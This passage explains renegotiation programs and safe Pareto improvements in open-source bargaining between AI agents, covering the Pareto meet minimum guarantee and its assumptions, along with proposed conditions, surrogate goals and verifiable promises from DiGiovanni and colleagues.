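The result concerns the Pareto meet minimum, the pair of each player's lowest payoffs on the Pareto frontier. In the running game this is (2, 1), because firm 1's lowest is 2, at (S,S), and firm 2's is 1, at (B,B). Each firm gets what it would have got by conceding everything. The firms can average these payoffs by repeating a three-week cycle of (B,B), (S,S) and a mismatch. Over 52 weeks they would earn 104 and 52, compared with 68 and 34 from the dispute between permanent enforcers.

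Under certain assumptions about beliefs, each player weakly prefers a program that would renegotiate at least this far. If players also choose the more accommodating program whenever two have the same expected payoff, each is certain to get at least their part of the Pareto meet minimum.

The proof enlarges the set of acceptable alternatives in any program a player might use. If the agents would otherwise attack each other and get (4/3, 2/3), firm 1's program adds every deal that gives firm 2 exactly 1 and firm 1 at least 2. Firm 2's program adds every deal that gives firm 1 exactly 2 and firm 2 at least 1. The only deal that both programs add is (2, 1).

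Firm 2 can't lose by making its addition if firm 1's program doesn't respond by becoming tougher. If firm 1's program accepts none of the added deals, the outcome stays the same. If it accepts one, the new outcome is at least as good for both, because every added deal is at least as good for both as the old outcome. This step also requires the selection function to be transitive, meaning that adding deals that are better for both never leads to a result worse for either. The same argument applies to firm 1, so both make their additions and their sets overlap.

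Firm 2's program adds these deals only when (4/3, 2/3) would otherwise be the outcome. If it always offered (2, 1), it could lose a better result with a different partner. For example, a more generous partner might have agreed to (1.9, 1.5), but the selection function might pick (2, 1) if that were also available.

Firm 2's fallback gives firm 1 no more than 2 because a higher payoff would encourage firm 1 to hold out. Suppose firm 2's program offered (2.5, 1.5) after a clash. Firm 1 would get 2 by conceding to (2, 2) but 2.5 by refusing, so it would refuse. With a fallback of (2, 1), firm 1 gets 2 either way. This is similar to Yudkowsky's rule that an agent can accept a worse deal as long as the other side doesn't profit from having refused the fair one.

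The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues work, explains the result for a wider audience in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024). In the post's main example, two nations can divide a territory worth 100 in any way, and each would lose 50 in a war. The guarantee rules out the war and leaves each nation at least as well off as if it had given up the whole territory, but it does not ensure that either nation gets any land.

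### Why the guarantee stops there

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that agents that keep renegotiating may never reach the frontier, even if every round has to improve the outcome for both.

Suppose firm 1 believes that if it concedes a tiny amount in each round, firm 2's program will eventually accept a deal that gives firm 1 almost 4. Firm 1 then has no reason to offer firm 2 much more than 1. If firm 2 has the corresponding belief about firm 1, it offers firm 1 only slightly more than 2. Both make progress in every round, but they finish just above (2, 1). For any margin, however small, some beliefs consistent with the theorem's assumptions leave both players within that margin of the Pareto meet minimum.

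### What the guarantee assumes

Two independently designed programs must be able to recognize each other as renegotiation programs, so their designers need a common format. The programs also need the same selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that agreeing on this function is a pure coordination problem, because players can adjust their sets to get the same outcome under any selection function. The proof also assumes that the players know all the payoffs and choose their programs independently of each other.

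The assumption that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate is harder to defend. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center in April 2026, DiGiovanni writes that the program with sets of alternatives needs reworking. It offers the fallback to any partner with a program of the same kind, however aggressively that partner bargains, so the partner has little to lose by becoming more aggressive. A program could instead offer the fallback only to partners that don't bargain harder because of it. DiGiovanni thinks this repair is probably straightforward but has yet to confirm it formally. The Center's 2024 post originally called the assumptions about beliefs mild, but a July 2026 update changed this to arguably strong.

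Even the repaired version might fail if agents respond to rough categories instead of the details of each other's code. For instance, an agent might bargain harder against every partner that uses safe Pareto improvements, whatever conditions that partner attaches. An agent might also refuse to take part to look aggressive, which a summary on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists as an obstacle.

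A safe Pareto improvement leaves both sides at least as well off if they keep their original strategies, but expecting one can change those strategies. In the running game, each firm chooses between insisting on one fairness rule and accepting either. If a clash leads to (2, 1), firm 1 gets 2 against an insistent partner whether it insists or gives way. Against a flexible partner, it gets 4 by insisting and 3 by being flexible. Insisting never leaves firm 2 worse off either. If both insist, they get (2, 1), which is worse for both than the (2.67, 1.33) they averaged in the mixed equilibrium when a clash paid nothing.

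DiGiovanni's agenda proposes two possible conditions to prevent this:

- Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if its partner had not taken part in the improvement.
- Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that its partner would not take part.

The first condition, participation independence, may be too weak. Suppose firm 1's designer chooses an insistent agent because firm 2 will probably offer a fallback. Once deployed, the agent makes the same demand whether or not firm 2 offers one, so it satisfies participation independence. But the designer would have chosen a more flexible agent if they had known there would be no fallback, so the agent fails the second condition, foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether agents need to satisfy the second condition.

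Timing may also matter, since agents don't always commit at the same time. In unpublished work, DiGiovanni has found that the main argument for renegotiation doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitments, but has yet to check this more precisely.

### What the agents need to see

The table compares the remedies when firm 1's agent wants (3, 1.5) and firm 2's wants (2, 2).

| Remedy | Payoffs | What the agents need to know about each other |
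|---|---|---|
| Permanent mutual attack | (1.33, 0.67) | Past moves |
| Accepting with a limited probability | Just under (2, 1) if firm 2 responds, or (1.75, 1.5) if firm 1 does | The demand, the other side's payoffs, and how often the other agent accepts |
| Armstrong's rule | (2, 1.5) | What the other agent considers fair |
| The same rule with a penalty of 0.1 | (1.94, 1.39) | Which deals the other agent will accept |
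| Fair sets | Depends on the sets | The other agent's fair set and mixed strategy |
| Renegotiation with sets of alternatives | At least (2, 1) | The other agent's code, including how it would respond to different programs |

Armstrong's rule gives the best result for honest agents, but it relies on them to state their views truthfully when exaggeration carries no penalty. Renegotiation guarantees less than Armstrong's rule delivers here, but the guarantee holds however high the original demands are. It also requires far more access to the other agent. Reading a program may be much easier than verifying how a large trained model would have acted against a different partner.

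DiGiovanni's agenda considers whether surrogate goals could reduce the need for such access. A surrogate goal is something a designer makes an agent care about so that others will threaten it instead of what the designer values. For example, firm 2's agent could care about scoreboard points that are worthless to firm 2. If the agent gives way to a threat against its points as readily as to a threat of lost earnings, and the threat against the points is slightly cheaper to carry out, firm 1's agent will threaten the points. When firm 2's agent refuses, firm 2 loses nothing. Firm 1 might need to verify only that the agent has this goal, not how it would respond to every possible program. But designers may have to add the goal before their agents make any other bargaining commitments.

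Promises that can be checked afterwards might require even less access. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on such promises. DiGiovanni describes a version in which agents first play a token game, and a rule then converts the outcome into actions in the real game. The two firms' agents could announce B or S, and their owners could promise to follow the three-week cycle that averages (2, 1) whenever the announcements differ. Each firm could check the other's moves against the promise without seeing any code. But the owners would first have to agree on the rule, and firm 1 would prefer that differing announcements lead to (B,B).
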